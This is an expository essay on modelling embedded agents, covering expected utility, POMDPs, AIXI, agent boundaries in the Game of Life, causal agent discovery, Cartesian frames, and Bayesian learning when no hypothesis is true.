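# Modelling Agents That Are Part of Their World: Decision Theory and Dynamical Accounts

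## What changes when the agent is part of the world

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its choice will lead to. An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a person, an animal or a robot. The standard models are *dualistic*, meaning that they separate the agent from the world and let the two affect each other only through fixed inputs and outputs. But every actual agent is an *embedded agent*, a physical part of the world it models and acts on. A person's brain obeys the same physics as the chair they sit on, and a robot's program runs on a chip that can overheat.

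The simplification is harmless for many purposes. It causes problems when, for example, the world contains a good prediction of the agent's choice or events in the world can alter how the agent thinks.

### Choosing from outside

The usual rule for choice under uncertainty is to maximise expected utility. One lists the available acts, the relevant states of the world, and the outcome of each act in each state. Each outcome is assigned a utility, a number that represents how much the agent prefers it. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry with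 free hands 10.

- Take the umbrella: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5
- Leave it at home: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

So she should take the umbrella. The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. If the three outcomes are worth 4, 2 and 8, she ranks them as before, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected value, 4.4 compared with 4.

The sum is easy because the weather does not depend on the walker. States are by definition outside the decision-maker's control, and the standard set-up requires that no state rule out any act. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory made such tables standard, also wanted a state to describe everything that might matter to the agent, as Thoma recounts in *Decision Theory*. For an embedded agent, these two requirements conflict. A state described that fully would include the condition of the agent's own brain, which may already settle what the agent will do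 and so rule out every other act.

Expected utility theory is still the prevailing account of how to choose means to one's ends. A 2022 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four major challenges to it: infinite value, incomparable goods, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion. None of these concerns the agent's relation to the world.

Most agents choose many times over, and learn something between one choice and the next. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe a robot finding its way around an office building with unreliable wheels and unreliable sensors. The standard model of such a problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has a set of world states, a set of actions and a set of observations, plus three functions:

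- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o when action a has led to s′.
- R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s.

The agent never sees the state itself. It keeps a belief b, which assigns a probability to each state, and after every action and observation it computes a new belief b′ by Bayes' rule:

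$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The denominator only makes the new probabilities add up to one. In an example from the same paper, a corridor has four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look alike. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise, and a robot that meets a wall stays put. The robot starts by assigning probability one third to each non-goal square. After it moves east and does not see the goal, it assigns 0.1 to the first square and 0.45 each to the second and fourth. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, it assigns 0.736 to the fourth square. A policy assigns an action to each belief, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

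The model describes the robot's position but not its thinking. Kaelbling and colleagues divide the agent into a state estimator, which performs the update, and a policy. Neither is part of the world's state, so nothing that happens in the corridor can slow the estimator down or rewrite the policy. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, traces the agent's uncertainty to two sources: different states can produce the same sensor reading, and a noisy sensor can give different readings of the same state. Both concern the world outside the agent, and the model has no way to represent an agent's uncertainty about its own next thought.

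### AIXI and why no world contains it

A POMDP planner starts with a correct model of its world. Marcus Hutter's AIXI does without one. It is a mathematical definition of an agent that assumes nothing about its environment except that some computer program could generate it. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes it in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

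The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program, a candidate for the agent's entire environment. U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Given q and the actions a₁ to aₘ, U produces a series of percepts, each made up of an observation o and a reward r. The last sum is over every program whose output matches a given series of percepts. The length of q in bits is ℓ(q), and the factor 2^(−ℓ(q)) gives shorter programs more weight. A program that is ten bits longer than another has 1/1024 of its weight. This weighting goes back to Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction.

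The square bracket adds up the rewards from the present step, k, to the agent's last step, m. The alternating sums and maxima look ahead over these steps, much as a chess program looks ahead through moves and replies. The sums average over the percepts that might arrive, and each "max" picks the best action for the situation the agent would then be in. The "arg max" returns the action for step k with the highest resulting value. The agent needs no separate learning rule, because the last sum excludes any program that fails to reproduce the percepts so far.

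AIXI considers every world a program could generate, gives simpler worlds more weight, discards those that conflict with its experience, and takes the action with the highest expected reward over the rest of its life. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents AIXI as the upper bound on a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, also giving simpler ones more weight.

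AIXI is uncomputable, meaning no program can work out its actions exactly. Hutter described it as *limit-computable*, that is, a program could keep revising a guess until it settled on the right answer, though nobody could tell when it had. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that an AIXI with an infinite lifetime is not even limit-computable under the original definition of value. One obstacle is that two actions can have exactly equal value, and such ties are hard to detect. A modified AIXI that chooses actions within a small margin of the best is limit-computable.

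AIXI is not computable, but the environments it considers are. (The technical papers also allow environments whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below, but AIXI is harder to compute than those too.) If one of these environments contained AIXI, the program for that environment would have to carry out AIXI's calculations, which would make AIXI computable. So no environment that AIXI can consider contains AIXI.

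The separation also shows in how the formula treats actions. Actions enter q from outside, so a hypothesis has to account for the percepts but not for what the agent does. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, mention the common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses the buttons but does not suppose that the game is simulating the player. Nothing that happens in the game overwrites the player's policy. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) instead consider hypotheses that each cover their own behaviour together with the environment's.

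*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that the dualistic assumption is accurate for actual games. Approximations of AIXI also had their early successes in games. One of them, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. These results are evidence for the approach, but they come from the setting that suits it best. Hutter imagined a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain and a reward that depends partly on its battery level. Such a robot could learn that a low battery comes before poor rewards, or before its percepts stop, but it has no hypothesis in which the battery powers the computation that picks its actions.

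### Four features of an embedded agent

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to contrast embedded agents with AIXI. Alexei plays a video game and can hold every possible version of it in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve, and she differs from Alexei in four ways.

Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels. A card player who means to reveal only her bet may also blush, and the other players can see it. Any list of Emmy's actions will similarly leave out some of the ways she affects the world. If the world contains a copy of her, or something that closely resembles her, it is unclear whether her decision controls one body or two.

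Emmy is also smaller than her world, so she has to simplify it. Someone planning a drive across town does the same when they use a rule like "avoid the bridge on Fridays" because they can't keep track of every other car. Emmy's size is a serious obstacle to Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a set of complete possible worlds and rules out those that conflict with the evidence, because she has no room to store even one of those worlds in full.

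Alexei works only on the game, but Emmy can also reason about herself and change herself. A student, for example, who notices that she forgets whatever she reads after ten at night can move her reading to the morning. It is hard for Emmy to make sure that such changes are improvements by her original standards. Self-knowledge also complicates choice. If Emmy can work out which act she will perform, it becomes unclear how she should evaluate the others. In the *five-and-ten problem*, this leads an apparently sensible agent to take five dollars when it could have had ten.

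Emmy is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, so physical causes can change her reasoning as well as her surroundings. Three glasses of wine, for example, change a driver's judgement. Her parts can also work against each other, as when a process she sets up to earn money for some larger purpose starts to pursue money at that purpose's expense.

Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating these as four separate problems. Emmy can improve herself because she has parts to rearrange, and a world much larger than she is has room for the copies that make her channels unclear. The umbrella sum assumed a dualistic model, in which a function takes an action and returns the probabilities of the percepts that may follow. Together, the four features undermine that assumption. Everitt and colleagues explain that, for an embedded agent, a hidden state of the world can influence both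 the percept and the action. Looking at cat pictures may be a way of putting off work, and it may also be evidence that the air in the room is bad. This raises the question of whether the agent should count that evidence when it values the act, which did not arise in the umbrella sum.

### Starting from the dynamics

One can also begin with the whole world and leave the agent until later. A *dynamical system* is a set of states, its *state space*, with a rule for how the state changes over time. If time goes in steps and the rule is f, then the state x at one step fixes the state at the next:

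$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t)$$

Under the laws of motion in physics, as Schoner (2023) notes, a system's initial conditions determine its later states. An *attractor* is a state, or a set of states, that the system approaches from anywhere nearby and then does not leave. The attractor's *basin* is the set of all starting states that lead to it.

A ball in a valley illustrates all of this. Its state is its position and velocity. Friction slows the ball until it rests at the bottom, which is the attractor. The basin consists of the positions and velocities from which the ball never clears the rim. The ball returns if it is pushed a little way up the slope, but rolls off somewhere else if it is placed beyond the ridge. Alex Flint uses this example in *The ground of optimization* as a very simple case of an *optimizing system*, a whole system that moves from a broad basin to a small target set despite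 disturbances.

The same tools apply to people. In *The dynamics of perception and action* (2006), William Warren treats a person and their surroundings as a pair of coupled dynamical systems, in tasks such as braking a car or bouncing a ball on a racquet. Attractors correspond to stable ways of doing the task. Warren still draws a line between the two systems, although both are the same kind of thing. Flint assumes no such line and treats the agent and the world as one system. Since this approach never separates the agent from the world, it doesn't need to explain how an agent made of ordinary matter fits into it.

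This description leaves out choice, because the rule f gives exactly one next state, while "arg max" needs several options to compare. The difference reflects the one between a *normative* theory, which concerns how agents should decide, and a *descriptive* theory, which concerns what they in fact do. The two kinds of theory are tested against different evidence. If a ball came to rest halfway up a smooth slope, that would show that the description of its dynamics was wrong. A walker who leaves her umbrella at home may have chosen badly by the standard of expected utility theory, but she has not refuted it. People depart from the theory's predictions in many real situations, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is right that this does not settle whether they ought to follow the theory.

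The expected utility formula can be used both to judge choices and to describe behaviour. Economists use it to predict behaviour, and Frank Ramsey used it to infer people's degrees of belief from what they do. Thoma distinguishes a further use, guiding someone who is making a decision. An act can be rational by the theory's standard even if the agent never calculated its expected utility, and people who are bad at such calculations may do better with a rule of thumb. So we cannot tell from a model's use of probabilities and utilities alone whether it is meant to advise, judge or describe an agent.

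Modelling an embedded agent means drawing its boundary, giving it beliefs small enough to fit inside the agent, assigning values to acts it will not perform, letting it predict itself while it is still deciding, and allowing for changes in its parts. A modeller who starts from the dynamics has the reverse task of finding the agent in the motion of the whole system and working out what it believes and wants. A single account would have to do both and show how to translate each description into the other.

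## Drawing the boundary of the agent

A modeller first has to choose which part of the world to count as the agent, because the physical world has no marked boundary around it. A chess computer could be the program, the program plus the chip it runs on, or both of these plus the person who moves the pieces, and each choice gives a different list of inputs and outputs. The modeller can look for a boundary in the laws of the world or in what would make a system behave differently, or can accept many boundaries and study how they relate. Some researchers think that whether something is an agent at all depends on how the modeller draws the boundary.

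### A patch of cells in the Game of Life

In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) start with the laws of a whole world and work out when a region inside it behaves like the agent of a dualistic model. The worlds they consider are *universal*, meaning they can carry out any computation given the right starting state. They are also *local*, meaning every part changes by the same rule, which depends only on nearby parts.

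Their example is John Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that are each black or white. A cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. People have built a universal computer out of patterns on this grid, so the grid could in principle run any agent program.

An *embedded automaton* is a finite set of cells divided into three groups: inputs X, outputs Y and internal cells Θ. An output function determines the outputs from the inputs and the internal state, and an update function determines the next internal state. In a learning agent, the internal cells would store what it has learned, and the update function would be its learning rule.

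Whether the dualistic picture fits depends on which outside cells can affect the internal ones. The k-step boundary of a set of cells, written bᵏ, consists of the outside cells that help to determine the set's colours k steps later. For a single cell, the one-step boundary is its eight neighbours and the two-step boundary is the 24 cells around it. Proposition 2 of the paper concerns automata for which, at some k,

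$$b^k(\Theta) = X$$

The inputs are then exactly the cells that can affect the internal state over k steps. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that such an automaton is equivalent to a policy with a memory, acting in a POMDP. The internal state k steps from now depends only on the present internal state and the boundary. If the boundary is the input, this is how a policy with a memory updates its memory. The rest of the grid affects the automaton only through the inputs, so it serves as the POMDP's hidden state.

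The dualistic picture is exact when nothing outside the agent can affect its internal state except through its declared inputs. Suppose a modeller counts only the cells along an automaton's left edge as inputs. A glider, a five-cell pattern that travels diagonally across the grid, could arrive from the right and hit the automaton's memory, so its next internal state would depend on cells that the model leaves out. The condition fails even if no glider ever comes, because it has to hold for every state of the grid.

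The modeller can fix this by counting all the surrounding cells as inputs, but there may be many. A square of 100 by 100 internal cells has 404 neighbours. If the automaton needs ten steps of Life for each step of its own, the boundary is ten cells deep and contains 4,400 cells. The fix also doesn't protect the automaton. A glider can still wreck the memory, and the damage will count as an update in the model, because the update function is whatever the grid does to those cells. That may not be the learning rule the designer had in mind.

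The hidden state in the proof is the state of the entire grid, including the automaton's own cells, so it already fixes the next output. To ask what a different action would have led to, the modeller has to overwrite the output cells by hand.

An automaton of this kind is a finite part of an infinite world. With ten internal cells, it has 1,024 possible internal states, so on a constant input it must start repeating itself within 1,024 steps. More generally, Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the size of an automaton's internal state space limits its capacity, and that some patterns of input and output are impossible for it. An automaton also has a minimum size and usually takes several steps of the world to complete one of its own, so it cannot follow the world in full detail or at full speed.

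They go on to propose a goal for such an agent, *interactivity*. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs x. The interactivity of an agent's behaviour over the next T steps is

$$\mathbb{I}_T = K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past})$$

An agent scores close to zero if it repeats one action, because its future is already simple, or if its behaviour has no pattern, because its past does not help describe its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but follows from what came before. The best achievable score grows with the automaton's capacity.

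K is uncomputable, so Lewandowski and colleagues use prediction errors instead in their experiment. They score the agent by how much lower the error is for a predictor that keeps learning than for a frozen one. The agent saw only its own actions, each a list of 1,000 numbers, and planned ten steps ahead with networks of up to four layers. The score collapsed for deep networks with a standard nonlinear step that sets negative values to zero. Deep linear networks, which lack this step, kept up their score by producing a slowly changing wave, and adding layers helped them much more than widening them did. Training over ten steps and four layers amounts to training a network 40 layers deep, and Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that instability at this depth may partly explain why the nonlinear networks did worse.

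The paper concludes that an agent in a big world should never stop learning. The experiment only weakly supports this as a general claim, because the score is zero by definition once the predictor stops learning. The experiment also includes no outside world, so it does not test the account of the boundary.

That account takes the laws of the world and a chosen region as given, and tests whether the region can be treated as a dualistic agent. It does not distinguish agents from other things, since an empty patch of the grid also meets the condition if all the cells around it count as inputs. An interface also does not show which side of it is the agent. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) points out that, in the usual definitions, swapping actions and observations turns every agent into an environment and vice versa.

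### What would make it act differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent under this definition, because it would set a different price if its customers cared more about price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe works as well as a plug, but it is not an agent because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

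Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The chances of getting the cheese are:

- Go right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7
- Go left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3

If the experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, the two numbers swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left. The experimenter has to keep the change in place over many trials so that the mouse can learn of it, because moving the cheese in a single trial changes what the mouse gets but not how it decides. Kenton and colleagues call this lasting change an intervention on a *mechanism*, the rule by which one variable depends on others.

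More interventions distinguish the mouse's goal from its means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adapting to how slippery the ice is, which shows that position mattered only as a means. Getting cheese is a goal because it leads to nothing further in the model and the mouse adapts to changes in where the cheese is. If the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, the mouse stops adapting altogether.

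The method starts from a list of variables and assumes that the experimenter can intervene on each variable and its mechanism. It tests every pair by varying one variable to see whether the other responds, while holding the rest fixed. It returns a diagram that labels some variables as decisions and others as goals, and groups them by agent. Kenton and colleagues prove that the diagram is correct under five assumptions, some of them demanding. For instance, the agents must respond optimally to every intervention, and the experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way, which is feasible in a software simulation but hardly with a firm.

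When the assumptions fail, the method can put the agent's boundary in the wrong place. It merges a human and a robot into one agent if they share a goal. It can also miss an agent whose choice affects its own payoff only through someone else's decision.

The boundary can also extend back in time. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold, so by this definition the thermostat is not an agent. But its designer would have built a different thermostat if she had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The same is true of most systems trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful behaviour), because the training process adapts to a changed environment but the finished policy does not.

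Drawing the boundary in the wrong place can mislead a modeller about a system's goals. In one common design, an *actor* chooses actions using the output of a *critic*, which tries to predict the reward. The actor and critic together try to influence the reward, but a modeller who counts only the critic as an agent will conclude that the system tries only to predict it accurately. Kenton and colleagues' method finds two agents in a detailed model of this design, and they show that a coarser model with a single agent is also accurate.

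The choice of variables also affects what counts as the decision and the goal. In a model that includes a thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, or the goal if the modeller leaves out the readings instead. Kenton and colleagues see no contradiction here, because each diagram correctly describes the same history at a different level of detail.

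*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the method needs mechanism variables, assumes that some variables represent the agents' goals, and gives a yes-or-no answer when a matter of degree would be more natural. The paper proposes a continuous measure based on how well assuming a goal predicts behaviour. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) keep the idea of adaptation but treat it as a matter of degree. Their table ranges from thermostats, which do not adapt, through language models, which adapt to their context, to humans, who can revise how they learn.

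### Many lines through one world

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, do not look for the correct line. They treat each way of dividing the world into agent and environment as a *frame* and study how frames relate. A frame has a set A of options for the agent, a set E of states of the environment, and a function that gives a possible world for each pair:

$$\cdot : A \times E \to W$$

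A small frame fits in a table. This one extends an example from Garrabrant's slides, *Cartesian Frames* (2020).

| Agent's option | Rain | Sun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carry an umbrella | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Carry none | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry one only if it rains | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry one only if it is sunny | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

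An agent that cannot see the weather has only the top two rows of the table as options. Looking out of the window adds the other two. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* uses this difference to define observation without an input channel. An agent can observe a fact if, for any two of its options, it has an option that matches the first when the fact holds and the second when it does not. It controls a fact if one option makes the fact true in every column and another makes it false in every column. In the full table, the agent observes the rain and controls the umbrella.

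No agent can both control and observe the same fact if the environment has at least one state. If the walker could observe, in this sense, whether she carries an umbrella, one of her options would be to carry one exactly when she carries none, which is true in no possible world.

The rows are ways for the agent to be, which need not be outputs. The card player who blushes when she bets was a problem for a list of actions, but a frame can include the blush in the row. The agent does not have to exist in every column. If a third column stands for a meteor that strikes before the walker is born, every entry in it is the same world, and she no longer controls whether she carries an umbrella. If the modeller assumes that there is no meteor, this deletes the column and she regains control.

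Garrabrant and colleagues also define operations that move the boundary. For example, suppose a footballer has three options, the footballer's teammates have four joint options between them, and everything else has five possible states. With the team as the agent, the table has 12 rows and 5 columns. If the modeller *externalises* the teammates, the footballer alone is the agent, and the table has 3 rows and 20 columns. Both tables contain the same 60 outcomes. The reverse operation, *internalising*, moves a choice from the environment into the agent.

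The theory assumes that the agent can choose freely among its options, and it gives a way to translate between boundaries. It contains no probabilities and describes only what an agent could do, not what it does or should do. It cannot be used to find an agent on a grid of cells, because someone must first specify the agent's options.

### Does agency depend on the frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether something is an agent depends on choices the observer makes. They start from four conditions for agency, taken largely from a 2009 paper by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that each depends on such a choice.

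An agent must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the world, depending on what the person is doing with it. For a program that learns with a neural network, the boundary could enclose the whole network or only its last few layers. Where the boundary is drawn can even affect which policy is best.

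An agent must also be the source of its own actions, as a bird is when it flaps its wings but a wall is not when a wrecking ball knocks it over. Abel and colleagues use Kenton and colleagues' method to tell such cases apart, and its results depend on the choice of variables.

An agent must have a goal, but any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. We need a further principle to rule out such empty goals, such as a preference for simple explanations.

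Finally, an agent must adapt to its inputs. A fixed rule that assigns an action to each input counts as adaptive if adapting only requires the output to change, but not if it requires the rule itself to change.

If all four conditions depend on a frame, so does agency. Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a proof and a formal definition of a frame to later work.

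*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this conclusion makes agency a property of the observer's perspective, and looks instead for an objective condition in how a system processes information. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that the conclusion leads to a regress, because if an outside agent must draw the boundary, then something must draw that agent's boundary, and so on. The regress would be serious if drawing the boundary made something an agent, but it is less serious if the boundary only describes a system that is already running. For example, a patch of cells in the Game of Life meets or fails Lewandowski and colleagues' condition whether or not anyone checks.

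I think the best reply is that agency is relative to a frame but the choice of frame is not arbitrary, although Abel and colleagues repeatedly call it that. Speed is also relative to a frame, but it has a definite value in each frame, and there are rules for converting between frames. The thermometer diagrams are similar. The trouble with goals comes from observing a system without intervening, and experiments of the kind Kenton and colleagues describe can rule out many of the empty goals. The rock, for example, does not take another route down when someone blocks its path. Tsiokos (2026) similarly argues in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* that choosing what to observe, and over what period, is part of specifying the system.

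Even with this reply, some dependence on the modeller remains. In the thermometer case, every modeller finds an agent, and they differ only over which variables are its decision and its goal. But a modeller who leaves out the thermostat's designer no longer finds an agent.

### How a boundary fails

A boundary that suits one purpose may fail when something affects the agent by a route the model doesn't count as an input. Wine, for example, changes a driver's judgement through the blood, so a model that lists only sights and sounds as inputs can't represent its effect. The glider similarly reached the automaton's memory from a side that wasn't treated as an input.

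A copy of the agent in the environment causes a different kind of failure. A frame must have a possible world for every combination of row and column. If the environment contains an exact copy of the walker in the same situation, there is no possible world in which she carries an umbrella and the copy doesn't. The modeller can count the copy's choice as part of the agent, but the agent is then in two places.

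The boundary of an agent can also move. Lewandowski and colleagues define an automaton by a fixed set of cells, but a glider shifts by one cell diagonally every four steps and soon leaves any fixed set. Memory raises a similar problem, as the title of *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) suggests. Someone who writes appointments in a diary relies on it much as they would on their own memory. If the diary counts as part of the agent while its owner carries it and as part of the environment once a colleague borrows it, no fixed list of inputs and outputs will fit both situations. A series of frames could represent the change, but the modeller would have to specify when each frame replaces the last.

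### Checks a modeller can run

Lewandowski and colleagues' condition suggests a test for leaks. The modeller holds the agent's internal state and declared inputs fixed, varies everything else, and checks whether the next internal state changes. If it does, the list of inputs is incomplete. The modeller can look for copies and other hidden links by checking whether each pairing of an option with an environment state could really occur.

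To test for adaptation, a modeller can change what the system's actions lead to and keep the change in place long enough for the system to detect it. The modeller can then cut the actions off from their effects and see whether the adaptation stops. The test is worth repeating with a variable added or removed, especially one that represents whoever designed or trained the system.

Tsiokos offers two checks against finding control where there is none. Both use *empowerment*, which measures in bits how much difference an agent's choice of actions can make to a later outcome. In the first check, a system with only one available action must score 0 bits, however active it looks. The second concerns an external schedule, such as a timer that switches a machine between two positions. The machine scores 1 bit if the modeller mistakes the schedule for the machine's own choice, but 0 bits if the modeller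 correctly treats the schedule as part of the world's state.

Another of Tsiokos's tests checks whether a coarse description of the agent stays valid over time. It starts from one label in the description, randomises the details the description leaves out, runs the system forward, and records the most common final label. It then repeats the procedure from that final label. If the two results differ, the description is unstable at the original label. In a small simulated world, every label failed this test over two-step runs without self-repair, and none failed with self-repair switched on.

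## Fitting the agent's beliefs inside a larger world

Once the modeller has drawn a boundary around the agent, the agent's beliefs have to fit inside it. A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses and a prior probability for each. The strongest guarantees for Bayesian reasoning assume *realizability*, meaning that the true process is on the list. Realizability holds for a POMDP planner with the right model and for AIXI in any computable environment. An agent smaller than its world can rarely count on realizability, so it needs guarantees that hold even when every hypothesis on its list is wrong.

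### Why the truth does not fit

Suppose a world consists of 100 cells, each black or white, and 20 of them make up the agent. The agent has 2²⁰ internal states, about a million. The other 80 cells have 2⁸⁰ possible arrangements, about 10²⁴. If each internal state stands for one exact hypothesis about the other cells, the agent can represent fewer than one arrangement in a billion billion, whatever code it uses. An exact model of the whole world is even harder to fit because, as Demski and Garrabrant note, it would have to include a model of the agent as big as the agent itself. Finite capacity also limits behaviour, as Lewandowski and colleagues proved for their automata.

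The counting argument allows some true hypotheses, because some worlds have short descriptions. "All 80 cells are white" is short, and the rules of the Game of Life fit in a few lines. But no agent's list of hypotheses can cover even all the worlds that a short program can generate. Suppose a lamp is connected to a computer that runs a copy of the agent's prediction program. Every second, the agent gives a probability that the lamp will next show red rather than green. The computer calculates the same number, then makes the lamp show green if it is 0.5 or more and red if it is less. The agent therefore never assigns a probability above 0.5 to the colour that appears.

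The sequence of colours is computable, because a program that combines the copy with the reversing rule generates it. But a Bayesian agent cannot have this program on its list. If it did, the program's probability would approach one as evidence accumulated, and the agent would start to predict the lamp correctly, which the wiring makes impossible.

This is a *diagonal argument*. Hilary Putnam used one in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to turn inductive reasoning into a formal logic, as *Solomonoff induction* (2026) recounts. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* proves that for every computable predictor there is a computable sequence on which it does no better than guessing. Producing the sequence takes a little more computation than the predictor uses, so the predictor's surroundings can't produce it if they have less computing power than the predictor. An embedded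 agent can't rely on this limit, because a world big enough to hold the agent may well have room for a copy of it and a lamp. The problem can also arise without a copy. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, someone tries to map the final route of a road while the builders look at each map and build something else.

### A coin that alternates

Bayesian reasoning does not break down as soon as realizability fails. Suppose a coin lands heads, tails, heads, tails, and so on without exception. The agent considers only two hypotheses, and both treat the flips as independent. On one, the probability of heads is 0.4, and on the other it is 0.7. The agent starts with equal confidence in each. A heads and a tails together have probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 on the 0.4 hypothesis and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 on the 0.7 hypothesis. After 100 flips, the odds in favour of 0.4 are

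$$\left(\frac{0.24}{0.21}\right)^{50} \approx 794 \text{ to } 1$$

The agent is now more than 99.8% sure of the 0.4 hypothesis, and it gives the next flip about a 40% chance of heads whether heads or tails is due. More flips only make it surer. If it had given a prior probability of one in a thousand to "the coin alternates, starting with heads", it would have favoured that hypothesis after ten flips. But Bayes' rule can't add a missing hypothesis, because it only moves probability between those already on the list.

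The posterior converges to the hypothesis with the lowest average *log loss*. The log loss of a forecast is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. The 0.4 hypothesis loses an average of 1.03 bits per flip, and the 0.7 hypothesis loses 1.13. A fair-coin hypothesis would lose 1 bit per flip, and the alternation hypothesis would lose none. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) gives general conditions under which the posterior converges even when all the hypotheses are wrong and the observations depend on each other in complicated ways.

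Without such conditions, the posterior may never settle. If the two hypotheses give heads a probability of 0.4 and 0.6, and the flips alternate between heads and tails, each heads-tails pair has probability 0.24 under both hypotheses. The agent's probability for the 0.6 hypothesis therefore keeps rising to 0.6 after each heads and falling back to 0.5 after each tails.

One guarantee survives in all these cases. The agent's probability for the data, P, is an average over its hypotheses, so it is at least the prior weight π(h) of any hypothesis h times the probability h gave to the data. Taking logarithms gives

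$$-\log_2 P(\text{data}) \le -\log_2 h(\text{data}) + \log_2 \frac{1}{\pi(h)}$$

With a prior of one half on each hypothesis, the agent's total loss is at most 1 bit more than that of the better hypothesis, for any sequence of flips, however long. A mixture of all computable predictors would have a similar bound against each of them, but, as *Solomonoff induction* explains, the mixture is not computable.

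Whether a wrong model is good enough depends on the decision. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the next flip is heads, and a buyer offers the agent 65 cents for each ticket. The agent sells, expecting to gain 25 cents per ticket, and gains 15 on average, so it makes the right choice despite its wrong model. At 45 cents it also sells, expecting to gain 5 cents, but loses 5 on average. If the buyer has noticed the pattern and buys at that price only before heads, the agent loses 55 cents every time and does not learn from it. A wrong model is good enough if the agent would make the same choice using the best hypothesis on its list as it would knowing the truth, and if nobody can pick out the occasions on which the two differ.

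The agent is also miscalibrated, since events it gives a 40% chance happen half the time. Demski and Garrabrant add that without realizability, the agent's estimates of averages and hidden variables can be bad, and it may not identify what causes what. They also note that AIXI's predictions have a loss bound without realizability, but all the known optimality results for its actions assume realizability. An agent can still use its forecasts to calculate expected utility, but the loss bound does not show that the resulting choices are good.

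### Learning only part of a pattern

An agent in a large world should learn the parts it can predict without having to predict the rest, but even an ideal Bayesian can fail to do this. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane studied binary sequences in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits may follow no computable rule. They showed that Solomonoff's original predictor may never fully learn the repetition if someone chooses the odd bits using the predictor's own forecasts. A version that rescales its probabilities to add up to one does learn the pattern.

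Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proves a more general result for a predictor with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that use the same device. If a computable rule covers part of a sequence, the predictor's forecasts converge to the rule wherever it applies. The rule can also be a range, such as "the chance of a 1 is between 0.2 and 0.3". (Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of choice that plans for the worst case, also works with incomplete models like these.)

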